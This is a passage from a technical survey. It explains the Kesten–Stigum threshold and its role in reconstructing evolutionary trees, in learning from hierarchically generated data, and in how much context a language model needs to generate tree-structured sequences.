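In 2001 Mike Steel conjectured that a number of characters proportional to log n is enough to recover any binary tree if all flip probabilities lie between a fixed positive minimum and a fixed maximum below 14.6%. Such trees are above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, so their leaves keep information about ancestors at any depth. If an algorithm could use this information to estimate the ancestors' sequences, it could compare neighbouring ancestors instead of distant leaves.

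Mossel, in *Phase Transitions in Phylogeny* (2004), turned this idea into a proof for balanced trees. When all edges have the same flip probability, the algorithm works in blocks of ℓ generations:

- Compute the correlation between every two leaf sequences. High correlations identify siblings, slightly lower ones cousins, and so on, which gives the lowest ℓ generations of the tree.
- For each node ℓ generations up, estimate its sequence by taking a majority vote among its 2^ℓ descendants, separately for each character.
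- Treat the estimated sequences as new leaves and repeat.

The estimates contain errors, but the errors at different nodes are independent and act like extra noise on the lowest edges. If each estimate has correlation η with the true value, the correlation between two estimated sequences is η² times the correlation between the true sequences. As long as η stays above a fixed level, increasing the number of characters by a constant factor compensates for the errors in every layer.

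Whether η stays above such a level depends on the threshold. When η is small, a majority vote over ℓ generations multiplies η by about √(2/π)·(ρ√2)^ℓ for large ℓ. This factor exceeds 1 for some ℓ if 2ρ² > 1, and for none if 2ρ² ≤ 1. At ρ = 0.8, the exact factors are 0.8 for one generation, 0.96 for two and 1.12 for three. Taking the majority over three generations at a time therefore strengthens a weak signal until it levels off.

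The probability of misjudging any relationship in the lowest layer is at most n²e^(−ck), where c depends on ρ but not on n. Higher layers have fewer nodes, so the probability of an error in any layer is at most 2n²e^(−ck). This is small once k is somewhat larger than (2/c) ln n. Mossel's later model of deep learning builds on the same layered procedure.

### A power of n below the threshold

Mossel's lower bound applies to every method. To see how it works, suppose the observer already knows four large subtrees completely and only has to find out which of the three ways of joining them is correct. The leaves depend on the answer only through the values at the four subtree roots. By the bound of Evans and colleagues, the leaves of a binary subtree with h generations hold at most (2ρ²)ʰ bits about its root per character, so k characters hold at most 4k(2ρ²)ʰ bits about the answer. If the three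 ways are equally likely, identifying the correct one with certainty takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

With a 20% flip probability, 2ρ² = 0.72. The bound then requires at least 6 characters for four subtrees of eight generations, which have 1,024 leaves in total, and at least 147 for eighteen generations, which give about a million leaves. This minimum grows like n^0.47, where n is the number of leaves. The general exponent for binary trees is 2 log₂(1/ρ) − 1. Mossel's full theorem shows that the probability of recovering a randomly chosen balanced tree from k characters is at most k divided by this power of n, up to logarithmic factors.

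The next table compares the growth rates. The actual sequence lengths also depend on constants, which can be large.

| Flip probability per edge | Growth of k | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 14.6% | log₂ n | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | At least n^0.47 | 26 | 697 |
| 25% | At least n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Below the threshold, Mossel's algorithm still works if the sequences are long enough to make up for the accuracy lost in each layer. The length it needs grows as a power of n, with an exponent about four times that of the lower bound. At a 20% flip rate, this is about n^1.9. The true exponent is between the lower bound's and the algorithm's.

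### Trees with uneven branches

In *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch proved Steel's conjecture for unbalanced trees too, under one extra assumption about edge lengths. An unbalanced tree has no uniform layers, so their algorithm grows many small subtrees at once and merges neighbouring ones. Sometimes the root of one subtree belongs on an edge inside another. The errors in the ancestral estimates would then no longer be independent, so the algorithm checks for such collisions and takes the affected subtrees apart.

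Errors in the estimated sequences also make ancestors look further apart than they are, by an unknown amount. Each estimate acts like a node joined to the true ancestor by an extra edge. Comparing four nodes removes this bias, because the length of each extra edge appears once in each of the three sums and cancels when one sum is subtracted from another.

When flip probabilities differ between edges, a plain majority vote over all the leaves of a deep subtree can fail even if every edge is on the favourable side of the threshold. The right weights for the leaves depend on flip probabilities that the observer does not know. Taking majorities one block of generations at a time solves this because it needs no weights.

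The extra assumption is that every edge length, measured by the distance D, is a multiple of some fixed Δ. The algorithm uses the same data to build subtrees and to estimate their ancestors' sequences, so the data could lead it to build exactly those subtrees on which the estimates are bad. There are too many possible subtrees to rule this out for each one separately. Under the assumption, the algorithm can round its length estimates to the exact values. It then makes the same choices as it would with perfect information, and the proof has to cover only the subtrees that arise from those choices. Daskalakis and colleagues conjecture that the assumption is unnecessary. Mossel's proof for balanced trees does not use it.

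The running time of their algorithm can grow like n¹⁰. In *Fast phylogeny reconstruction through learning of ancestral sequences*, Mihaescu, Hill and Rao (2008) reduced this to n³ with the same requirement on sequence length.

### Ancestors hidden in the distances

Steel offered $100 to whoever determined whether log n characters are also enough for methods that only use distances between pairs of leaves. Roch showed in *Phase Transition in Distance-Based Phylogeny Reconstruction* (2011) that they are, again for edge lengths that are multiples of a fixed Δ. As long as dλ² > 1, the result holds for any number of values and every reversible model, meaning one in which the process looks the same forwards and backwards in time.

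Roch's method averages over many pairs of leaves. For two sibling nodes, each with h generations of descendants, the average correlation over all pairs with one leaf below each node is proportional to the average product of the two leaf sums. Each leaf sum estimates its node's value, so averaging distances implicitly recovers ancestral sequences.

We can calculate how much this helps from the variance formula for the leaf sum. The table gives the number of characters at which the correlation between the two sides is as large as its random error.

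| Flip probability | Generations h | One pair of leaves | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18,000 | 11 |
| 10% | 20 | 140 million | 12 |
| 20% | 10 | 5.8 billion | 28,000 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 20 million |

Averaging helps at both noise levels, but only with 10% flips does the requirement stop growing with depth.

### Maximum likelihood

Most biologists instead use maximum likelihood, which finds the tree and edge lengths that give the observed sequences the highest probability. The best earlier guarantee for this method required a sequence length exponential in n. Roch and Sly (2015), in *Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference*, proved that a power of n is always enough, and that log n is enough above the Kesten–Stigum threshold. They too assume that edge lengths are multiples of a fixed number.

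Maximum likelihood never estimates ancestral sequences explicitly, so Roch and Sly's proof instead compares the leaf distributions of different trees. They show that the more two trees differ, the larger the total variation distance between these distributions. Many trees are very different from the true one, but they are easy to rule out, so the total probability of choosing a wrong tree stays small.

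Finding the most likely tree is NP-hard in the worst case. But on long enough sequences generated by the model, the fast algorithms above find the true tree, which is then very probably also the most likely one. Roch and Sly cite a proof that neighbour joining, a widely used distance method, can instead need exponentially long sequences at any flip rate.

### Four letters and more

In the Jukes–Cantor model, where DNA has four letters and all substitutions are equally likely, the condition 2λ² = 1 corresponds to a 22% chance of a change per edge. Below this rate, a number of characters proportional to log n is enough to recover the tree. Nobody has proved that 22% is the exact limit, since the corresponding question about recovering the root's value on a binary tree with four possible values is also open.

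With larger alphabets, the Kesten–Stigum threshold is not the limit for recovering trees. Mossel, Roch and Sly (2010), in *On the inference of large phylogenies with long branches*, studied balanced binary trees whose edges all have λ above some fixed number greater than ½. They proved that log n characters are enough if the alphabet is large enough, and that a power of n is necessary when no method can recover the root. The number of characters needed thus depends in general on whether the root can be recovered, and the Kesten–Stigum threshold determines that number only where it also determines root recovery.

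In the extreme case, the alphabet is unlimited and every change produces a new value. This model approximates data such as the order of genes along a chromosome. Mossel and Steel's *How much can evolved characters tell us about the tree that generated them?* gives an explicit bound for it. If the probability of a change is between 5% and 25% on every edge, about 1,870 characters are enough to find the tree of 1,000 species with 99% probability, and about 3,260 are enough for a million species. The number of characters needed begins to grow as a power of n, the number of species, when the probability of a change reaches ½, where dλ = 1.

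### How far real sequences fit the model

Real branches vary greatly in length, and very short ones take many characters to detect. An edge of length l changes correlations by an amount proportional to l, so detecting it against an error of 1/√k takes about 1/l² characters. Mossel and Steel note that this many are needed even with four species. The log n results for two values all assume a fixed minimum branch length, so this dependence on l is hidden in their constants.

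Estimating the edge lengths is a separate problem. Steel found an example with four leaves and two characters in which several sets of lengths fit equally well. In *Sample Complexity of Branch-length Estimation by Maximum Likelihood*, Clancy, Lyu and Roch (2025) assume the tree is known and flips are rare enough to put the process far above the threshold. With enough characters, the likelihood then has a single peak within a region around the true lengths, and the region's width along each edge does not shrink as the tree grows. A standard search that starts close enough to the true lengths converges quickly to this peak. On balanced trees, a number of characters polynomial in n is enough, and edge lengths need not be multiples of a fixed number.

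The positive results also assume that sites, the positions in a DNA sequence, evolve independently and at the same rate. In real DNA, some sites change much faster than others, and neighbouring sites can influence each other. Daskalakis and colleagues list extending their theorem to varying rates as an open problem. Variation is not always harmful, because slowly changing sites preserve older information.

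Mossel and Steel's limits on recovering deep branching apply even when sites depend on each other. In one example, four groups of 100 species separated at least a billion years ago, and each site changes once every 50 million years on average. Inferring how the groups are related, with a probability above one half of being correct, requires at least 160 million sites. (Mossel and Steel give 700 million, but their calculation includes only 100 of the 400 species.) This example assumes that all sites change at the same rate, and even a modest share of slow sites would weaken the limit considerably.

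Species can also interbreed, so lineages can merge as well as split. *Bounds on the sequence length sufficient to reconstruct binary level-1 phylogenetic networks* (Frohn, Holtgrefe and colleagues, 2025) gives the first general bounds for networks in which the resulting loops do not overlap. Its method compares leaves without estimating ancestral sequences. When the network's depth is of order log n and the flip probabilities lie between fixed bounds, the number of characters the method needs is a power of n.

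Much of the tree is still recoverable when some branches are too long. In a binary tree, the fraction of nodes at least s generations away from every leaf is at most of order 2⁻ˢ, so most branching events are close to the present. Mossel and Steel cite a proof that log n characters are enough to recover separate subtrees that together contain most of the edges, even below the threshold. The algorithm of Mihaescu and colleagues finds such subtrees without being given the edge lengths in advance. It stops joining subtrees when the remaining edges are too short to detect or too long for reliable ancestral estimates.

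## Learning to classify hierarchically generated data

Biologists reconstruct an evolutionary tree using only the sequences at its leaves. Suppose some leaves also carry labels, such as "dog" or "mammal", and the task is to label the rest. Mossel's *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (2018, first circulated in 2016) turned this task into a model of learning. He wanted an example in which learning provably requires more than simple statistics of the labelled data.

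### Labels on the leaves of one tree

The task is to classify the N = dʰ leaves of a single tree. Every node holds a string of k letters from an alphabet of q letters. In the basic version of the model, each position in the string follows its own Potts channel with copying probability λ. A label applies to a node and everything below it, so "mammal" might cover one large branch and "dog" a smaller branch inside it. The observer sees the strings of all the leaves and the labels of some of them, but not the tree.

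To determine how far up the tree a label reaches, Mossel requires two labelled examples whose last common ancestor is the top node of the label's branch. An observer who has recovered the tree can then give the label to every leaf below that node.

Mossel proves that an efficient algorithm recovers the tree and completes all such labels with high probability if k is at least a constant times log N and either dλ² exceeds 1, or dλ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin and the alphabet is large enough. The algorithm is the layered method Mossel developed for evolutionary trees.

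The theorem also covers two harder versions of the model, in which a letter's meaning changes from node to node, as it might between the layers of a neural network. In one, every edge applies its own permutation to the alphabet, so the algorithm compares two strings under every possible relabelling of the letters and keeps the best match. In the other, a permutation of the q² possible pairs of letters rewrites each pair after the noisy copying, and which letters are paired changes from one generation to the next. Mossel warns that none of the three versions is a realistic model of images or language.

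### Shallow and local algorithms

Mossel defines two restricted kinds of algorithm and calls learning deep if it is neither.

- A shallow algorithm sees the unlabelled leaves in full, but only a summary of the labelled ones. For each label and each position in the string, the summary gives the number of labelled leaves with each letter. It may also include joint counts for groups of positions, up to a fixed group size.
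- A local algorithm sees the labelled leaves in full, but must label each remaining leaf without looking at the other unlabelled leaves. This is close to ordinary supervised learning.

Both kinds fail on a simple family of examples. Let d = 4, and let the four branches below the root have four different labels in random order. In each branch, all leaves below two of the top node's four children are labelled, and the task is to label the leaves below the other two. A random guess is right 25% of the time.

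The success rate of local algorithms exceeds 25% by at most a term of order kqλʰ. If k is of order log N, this term vanishes for every fixed λ below 1, so local algorithms fail both above and below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. They fail because a single leaf retains almost nothing of its distant ancestors. With λ = 0.4 and ten generations, a leaf inherits any given letter of its branch's top node with probability 0.4⁹, or 0.026%, so a string of 100 letters contains on average only 0.03 inherited letters. An algorithm that also sees the other unlabelled leaves can combine them to estimate the letters of a common ancestor.

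A shallow algorithm can do this too, which may let it sort the unlabelled leaves correctly into four groups. But to match labels to groups, it must estimate ancestors from the counts of the labelled leaves. Mossel proves that if dλ² < 1, the algorithm's success rate is at most 25% plus a term of order k/Nᵅ, for some α > 0.

The proof combines two earlier results, on the census and on noisy leaves. Mossel and Peres proved that the census of a deep enough subtree depends on the value of its top node only with some small probability δ. The census of a much deeper tree therefore gives no more information about its root than seeing each node of a higher generation with probability δ would. Janson and Mossel proved that information this sparse decays exponentially with depth. The same holds for joint counts, because several positions taken together form a channel with more values but the same second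 eigenvalue.

### Between dλ = 1 and dλ² = 1

At d = 4 and λ = 0.4, dλ is 1.6 and dλ² is 0.64. In the example with four labels, an efficient algorithm labels every leaf correctly if the alphabet is large enough, while shallow algorithms do no better than chance. With four children per node, the same is true for any λ between 0.25 and 0.5, although the required alphabet grows as λ approaches 0.25. In this model, the Kesten–Stigum threshold is therefore the point below which shallow algorithms fail, though other efficient algorithms can still succeed there.

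For two letters, the two limits coincide, because below the threshold strings of order log N letters are too short for any method.

The theorem on shallow algorithms applies only below the threshold. Above it, the counts give some information about the ancestor at every position, so a number of positions proportional to log N should be enough to match the four groups to their labels. Mossel conjectures that when the alphabet changes from edge to edge, shallow algorithms fail whenever dλ⁴ < 1. For d = 4, this would raise the limit from λ = 0.5 to about 0.71. He also conjectures that when letters interact in pairs, shallow algorithms fail for all λ except those exponentially close to 1.

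In this argument, "shallow" describes the statistics that an algorithm may use, so a shallow algorithm may process the unlabelled leaves with a network of any depth. The successful algorithm is a procedure that Mossel designed with full knowledge of the model, not a trained neural network. He leaves open whether standard deep learning training methods would also succeed. The bounds on polynomial degree and circuit depth discussed earlier do not settle this, because they concern computing a rule, not finding it by training.

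### A linear classifier trained on whole trees

*Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data*, from November 2026, analyses the training of a simple learner, a linear classifier. Each example is an entire binary tree instead of a single leaf. The input is the values of the N leaves, each +1 or −1, and the label is the value of the root. The classifier gives every leaf a weight and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. Training chooses the weights that minimise the logistic loss, a standard measure of error, on P independent examples, plus a penalty on large weights.

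With unlimited examples, the classifier learns to weight all leaves equally, so it approaches the plain leaf sum. Swapping the two subtrees below any node leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and a sequence of such swaps can move any leaf to any position. Since the loss is convex, averaging the best weights over all these swaps gives equal weights that achieve the same loss.

The number of examples this takes can be worked out from a simpler learning rule, whose weights are the average of the training patterns, each multiplied by its root's value. To see how well these weights classify a new tree, we multiply that tree by its own root's value too, and then multiply it node by node by one of the training trees. The product is +1 at the root and changes sign along an edge if exactly one of the two trees does, so it is again a broadcast process, but with correlation ρ² instead of ρ.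 The classifier's score, multiplied by the correct answer, is the average of the leaf sums of P such product trees, one for each training example.

For a product tree, the Kesten–Stigum threshold is at 2ρ⁴ = 1, which corresponds to a flip rate of 8.0% in the original trees. If the flip rate is lower, a single training example is enough to beat chance at any depth. If it is higher, the variance of a product tree's leaf sum, divided by its squared mean, grows like (2ρ⁴)⁻ʰ. Averaging out this variance takes a number of examples that grows at the same rate, which is Nʷ with

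ω = 1 − 2 log₂(2ρ²).

(The exponent in Nʷ is ω.) The study finds the same growth for the trained classifier, whatever the details of the loss and the penalty. The exponent rises from 0 at a flip rate of 8.0% to 1 at the critical rate of 14.6%. The table gives the number of examples at which, by the study's formula, the signal and the error in the learned weights are equal in size.

| Flip rate | Exponent ω | Examples for 65,536 leaves | Examples for 1,048,576 leaves |
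|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 | 72 | 169 |
| 12% | 0.58 | 1,300 | 6,500 |
| 14% | 0.90 | 33,000 | 390,000 |

The study calls this range "below the reconstruction threshold" because the noise level is below its threshold value. In terms of dρ², the whole range is above the threshold, with 2ρ² between 1 and √2.

For flip rates in this range, the error falls twice as the number of examples increases, a pattern known as double descent. It first drops at around Nʷ examples, from 50% to nearly the error of the leaf sum. When the number of examples becomes comparable to N, a classifier with a weak penalty starts to fit accidental features of its training set, and the error rises. It peaks at between one and ten examples per leaf, then falls back to the error of the leaf sum. A stronger penalty flattens the peak. In the limit of infinite depth, a long plateau separates the two drops. In simulations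 with up to 65,536 leaves, both drops are visible, but the minimum between them is somewhat above the leaf sum's error.

These predictions come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. The calculation uses the exact distribution of the leaf sum and assumes that all other fluctuations are normally distributed. It matches the simulations closely with as few as one example per 10,000 leaves.

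The leaf sum is already nearly optimal, so a deeper network could gain little on these data. According to the study, such a network might show a third drop in error, towards that of belief propagation, but the drop would probably be hard to see in experiments.

### The random hierarchy model

Depth matters much more in the random hierarchy model. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced this model to measure how many examples deep networks need. Each level of the tree has its own vocabulary of v symbols, and each symbol has m production rules. Each rule replaces the symbol with an ordered list of d symbols from the next level down. The rules are random but stay fixed for the whole data set. To generate an example, one starts from a class label at the root and replaces every symbol using one of its m rules, chosen at random, level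 by level down to the leaves.

The model differs from the broadcast process in two ways. A parent's rule determines all its children together, so siblings are not independent given their parent. Also, no two symbols can produce the same tuple, so an observer who knows the rules can work upwards from the leaves and identify the class with certainty. The only difficulty is learning the rules from training data that contain just the leaves and the class.

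Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of various depths on such data. Deep networks learned the task from about

P = n_c·mʰ

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Networks with only two layers needed a fixed fraction of all the distinct inputs that the rules can generate. The next table compares these numbers for two children per node and m = v = n_c = 8.

| Depth h | Leaves | Examples for a deep network | Distinct inputs |
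|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The number of training examples that deep networks need is a power of the number of leaves, while the number of distinct inputs grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Depth alone is not enough, because deep networks failed when trained in the "lazy" regime, where the internal weights hardly change and the network does not develop new features.

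### Finding synonyms by counting

Deep networks succeed by discovering synonyms, which are the m tuples that the same symbol can produce. Synonyms are interchangeable, so they are all equally likely to occur with any given class, while tuples from different symbols usually differ in how likely they are to occur with each class. A learner can therefore group tuples by how often they occur with each class, replace each group with a single symbol, and repeat the process one level up.

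The number of examples needed follows from comparing this signal with the sampling error. From a given class, about mʰ sequences of rule choices lead to a particular place among the leaves. They are spread over mv possible tuples, so each tuple gets about mʰ/(mv) of them. If the choices behave as if they were independent, this number varies between tuples by a relative amount of about √(mv/mʰ), which is the size of the signal. In a training set of P examples, about P/(n_c·mv) come from a given class and have a given tuple at that place. The relative sampling error is therefore about √(n_c·mv/P), which equals the signal when P = n_c·mʰ.

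Cagnetta and colleagues checked this explanation by exchanging synonyms in the inputs of trained networks. The internal representations stopped changing when synonyms were exchanged at about the same number of training examples that the networks needed to learn the task. For three-level data, this happened at all levels of the hierarchy at once.

They also compared the formula roughly with real data, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. If we assume three levels and 5 to 15 rules per symbol, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, similar to what modern networks need. The numbers of levels and rules are guesses, so the agreement is only weak evidence that images have this structure.

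### Transformers and convolutional networks

The same counting argument predicts how performance improves with more data. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the last leaf of a sequence from all the others. They compared transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position.

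Both architectures learned in stages, first using only the last leaf's nearest neighbours and then ever longer stretches of the sequence. To use a longer stretch, a network has to identify the hidden symbols above it, which it does through their correlation with the last leaf. This correlation weakens with distance in the tree, so each further stage takes more examples.

A transformer must identify the hidden symbols separately at each distance from the last leaf. A convolutional network can learn to recognise them close to the last leaf, where the correlation is strongest, and then apply the same filter elsewhere. It can also relate the last leaf directly to the hidden symbols it has identified, instead of to the leaves below them. The table shows the predicted number of examples for two children per node, v = 16 and m = 4.

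| Leaves in the usable stretch | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 8 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 16 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

Let f = m/vᵈ⁻¹ be the fraction of all possible tuples that the rules use. Each stage multiplies the excess loss, the part of the prediction error that a perfect learner would avoid, by about f. For a transformer, the excess loss then falls with the number of examples P as

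P^(log f/(2 log m)),

and for a convolutional network as P^(log f/log m), which is twice the exponent. In the example, f = 1/4, so the exponents are −1/2 and −1. To reduce the excess loss tenfold, a transformer needs a hundred times as many examples and a convolutional network only ten times as many.

The measured learning curves followed these predictions for several values of m and v, but each curve covers only a few stages because the trees had only four levels. To test whether the shared filter explains the difference, Cagnetta and colleagues also trained networks that process the same small groups of inputs but learn a separate filter for each position. These networks matched the convolutional ones at first, but in the later stages they improved only as fast as the transformers.

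### A proof for deep convolutional networks

The formula n_c·mʰ originally rested on experiments and a heuristic calculation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from about mʰ examples, up to factors that grow more slowly. The network's size and the number of training steps are at most a power of mʰ.

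Their network has one layer for each level of the tree, and they train the layers one at a time, starting at the leaves. Each layer learns to predict the class from a single tuple, the first one at its level. The prediction is poor, but the layer's output approximates the probability of each class given that tuple. These probabilities are the same for all synonyms, so the output can serve as a name for the hidden symbol one level up. The next layer takes these names as input.

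Small errors in the names could grow from layer to layer. To prevent this, each layer first passes its input through a large set of random sine and cosine functions. These functions turn slightly different versions of the same tuple into nearly identical vectors, and different tuples into nearly perpendicular ones. As a result, the accuracy a layer needs from the one below depends only logarithmically on the accuracy it must achieve. The bottom layer needs the most examples, because its tuples are furthest from the class and have the weakest correlation with it.

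The main condition is that tuples that are not synonyms, l levels from the class, must differ in their class probabilities by at least order m^(−l/2), the value the heuristic calculation predicts for random rules. Ren and colleagues prove that this condition holds with high probability for a slightly restricted kind of random rules when m, v and d grow in proportion to log N.

The proof does not cover the usual training method, which updates all layers together. It also assumes that the learner knows d and can divide the leaves into the correct tuples. It shows only that deep networks succeed. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples still rests on the experiments and heuristic arguments of Cagnetta and colleagues.

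### Comparison with the Kesten–Stigum condition

Neither the formula n_c·mʰ nor the theorem of Ren and colleagues contains a condition like dλ² > 1, but the two settings can be compared by how fast correlations decay. In the broadcast process, the squared correlation between a node and its ancestor is multiplied by λ² with each generation. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated in 2025 that in the random hierarchy model it is multiplied on average by 1/m. Substituting 1/m for λ² in the Kesten–Stigum condition gives m < d.

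This correspondence is only an analogy. Each of a node's children has its own transition probabilities, so there is no single λ, and the dependence between siblings violates the assumptions of the broadcasting results.

The analogy does predict when weighted leaf counts fail. Suppose the rules use every possible tuple, so that m = vᵈ⁻¹, and there are as many classes as symbols. All leaf patterns are then equally likely, so the leaves are independent. A single leaf accounts for about m⁻ʰ of the variance of the class. The contributions of independent leaves add up, so the best weighted sum of all dʰ leaves accounts for about (d/m)ʰ, the counterpart of (dλ²)ʰ. For d = 2 and m = 8, this fraction is 1.6% at three levels and about one part in a million at ten.

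Deep networks nevertheless learn these data. The experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues include a case with two children and eight rules per symbol, where the counterpart of dλ² is 0.25, far below the threshold. As in Mossel's model with a large alphabet, the condition limits what simple counts can achieve, but not learning as a whole.

Weak correlations instead raise the number of examples needed for learning. In broadcast notation, mʰ is λ⁻²ʰ, the number of examples needed to detect a correlation of λʰ, since the sampling error with P examples is 1/√P. At m = d, this number equals the number of leaves N, but nothing else changes. More examples help whether m is above or below d, because the leaves always determine the class. In the two-valued broadcast process below the threshold, by contrast, no amount of training can make up for the information missing from the leaves.

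Learning does fail when the correlations disappear completely, which corresponds to λ = 0. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by choosing rules for which every tuple, at every level, is equally common in all classes. The leaves still determine the class, but a learner can no longer find synonyms by counting. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest case, with two symbols, two rules and two classes, is the parity problem, in which the class depends on whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even. Parity is a standard example of a function that gradient-based training cannot learn efficiently. Kernel regression fails similarly on broadcast channels with λ = 0.

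## Generating hierarchical sequences with limited context

The leaves of a tree, read from left to right, form a sequence, so the broadcast process can serve as a simple artificial language. A language model generates such a sequence one symbol at a time, and each symbol can depend directly only on a limited stretch of the preceding ones, called the context. In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) asked how long the context must be to generate whole sequences correctly. They studied two-valued symmetric signals, where every sequence is possible but some are far more likely than others, and random proper colourings, where many sequences are impossible.

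### One block at a time

The best predictor with a context of k symbols gives the exact probability of each next symbol given the previous k. For ordinary text, nobody can estimate these probabilities by counting, since even a two-letter alphabet has about 10³⁰ contexts of length 100. For the broadcast process, belief propagation computes them. Gaitonde and colleagues assume that a trained transformer behaves like this predictor, derive the statistics of the sequences it would generate, and compare them with the statistics of sequences generated by real transformers.

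The assumption may not hold for every channel. Transformers with limited numerical precision can provably compute only what TC⁰ circuits can. Such circuits cannot infer the root's value better than chance on the 16-value channel of Moitra and colleagues, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

To keep the mathematics manageable, the theory generates whole blocks instead of single symbols. A block consists of the dʷ leaves below one node, and w is the context depth. The first block comes from the true process. For every later block, the generator has only the preceding block to go on, and it takes two steps:

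- It draws a random number s, the number of generations from the tops of the two blocks up to their last common ancestor. In a deep tree, neighbouring blocks have s = 1 with probability 1 − 1/d, and each further generation is d times less likely.
- It draws the new block from the broadcast process, given the preceding block and s.

Any two neighbouring blocks therefore have the same joint distribution as a randomly chosen pair of neighbours in the true language, and errors appear only over longer distances.

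### The missing variance

The second step amounts to drawing a value for the top of the preceding block from its posterior distribution, then passing this value up s edges and down s edges to the top of the new block. The drawn value has correlation z with the actual one, where z is E[M²] for a tree of depth w. The path preserves a correlation of α, the average of ρ²ˢ, which is (d − 1)ρ²/(d − ρ²) in a deep tree. The tops of two blocks that are j places apart then have correlation

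α(αz)ʲ⁻¹.

In a sequence generated with limited context, the correlation between two blocks decays exponentially with the number of blocks between them. In the true language, blocks about dᵏ places apart typically have a common ancestor about k generations up, so their correlation is about ρ²ᵏ, which decays only as a power of the distance.

Above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, this difference changes the variance of the leaf sum. When both w and h − w are large, Gaitonde and colleagues prove that the generated sequences satisfy

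ln(Var(S)/N) ≈ w ln(dρ²) + ln A,

while the true language has h in place of w and a constant C in place of A. Here C = (d − 1)ρ²/(dρ² − 1), from the variance formula for the leaf sum, and A = C + 2α/(1 − αz). The term C comes from the variance within a block, and the other term from the correlation with nearby blocks. Distant blocks contribute almost nothing, so a longer sequence just adds more nearly independent pieces.

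In the earlier example with d = 3, h = 8 and ρ = 0.9, the true variance is nearly 1,400 times the number of leaves. For a generator with blocks of 81 leaves (w = 4), the finite-size version of the formula gives a factor between 187 and 229, depending on the exact value of z. The standard deviation of the sum is then 1,100 to 1,200, compared with about 3,000 in the true language. At this noise level, the generator's factor grows as the context length to the power 0.81, and the true factor grows as N to the same power. The context length must therefore grow in proportion to N to keep the generator's variance from
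becoming a smaller and smaller fraction of the true variance.

The shape of the distribution changes too. Kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution and 1 for a variable that takes only two opposite values. The paper's moment formulas give a kurtosis of about 1.28 for the true language in deep trees at d = 3 and ρ = 0.9. The distribution of its sum has two humps, one for each root value, with means of ±2,824 at depth 8. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that the kurtosis for the block generator tends to 3. Most true sequences lean clearly towards +1 or −1, while the generated ones cluster around an even balance. They compare this to a long answer to a yes/no question that favours neither side.

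The theorem covers only generators that reproduce the local statistics correctly. Taken literally, Gaitonde and colleagues therefore claim too much when they conclude that any model without extra memory needs a context proportional to N to match even simple global statistics. A generator that repeats its last symbol and switches sign about once in 1,500 leaves would match the true variance with a context of one symbol. But its neighbouring leaves would almost always agree, while in the true language nearly one sibling pair in ten differs.

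### The same test below the threshold

Below the threshold, the true variance divided by N converges as the tree deepens, so a generator with limited context loses little variance. On the three-child tree with 25% flips, the limit is 3. For very long sequences, the block generator's ratio stays at about 2.49 with blocks of 81 leaves and 2.84 with blocks of 6,561. Kurtosis does not distinguish the generated sequences from the true ones either, because both leaf sums are approximately normal below the threshold.

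The generated sequences are still wrong, but showing this requires other statistics. In the same example, the tops of the first and third blocks in a family of three siblings have a correlation of 0.25 in the true language and less than 0.04 in the generated one. Multiplying the leaf sums of these two blocks and averaging over many families reveals the difference. The leaf sum stops being a useful test of long-range structure at the Kesten–Stigum threshold, but a short context does not become sufficient there.

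### A memory of order log N

A generator with a small amount of extra memory does not need a long context. Gaitonde and colleagues let the generator keep notes that it can read and rewrite between steps but that are not part of the output. They call this reasoning, by analogy with the intermediate text that language models write before an answer. They prove that a memory of order (h − w) log(dq) bits is enough to sample exactly from the true language, for any channel on q values. Even at w = 0, where the generator produces one leaf at a time, this is only of order log N.

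The proof constructs a generator that walks through the tree from left to right. Its memory holds the current position and the values on the path from the root to the current leaf's parent. To produce the next leaf, the generator goes up to the nearest ancestor with an unvisited child and uses that ancestor's stored value to draw new values down the next branch through the channel. It then outputs the leaf and overwrites the lower part of the stored path. This gives the exact distribution because, given an ancestor's value, its unvisited branches are independent of everything generated so far.

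For d = 3, h = 8 and two values, the path takes 8 bits and the position about 13, so 21 bits replace a context of thousands of leaves. The procedure works equally well above and below the threshold. The theorem does not rule out a procedure that uses less memory.

This little memory is enough because a tree passes little information from one part of the sequence to the next. In this example, the leaves generated so far share at most 8 bits with all the leaves still to come, since the path separates the two. Natural language may not have this property, and Gaitonde and colleagues leave testing it to future work. *L²M* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a language model's stored state must grow with the mutual information in long texts. If the information shared between the two halves of a text grows faster than the logarithm of its length, a short context with a memory of order log N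 cannot be enough.

### Transformers trained on the two-valued language

To test the theory, Gaitonde and colleagues trained ten-layer versions of nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. The training data came from the three-child tree with h = 8 and ρ = 0.9, where dρ² = 2.43. After every three leaves they inserted a punctuation mark whose type showed the size of the subtree that had just ended. The 6,561 leaves and their punctuation make 8,747 symbols. Each model trained on between 1.6 and 5.2 billion symbols.

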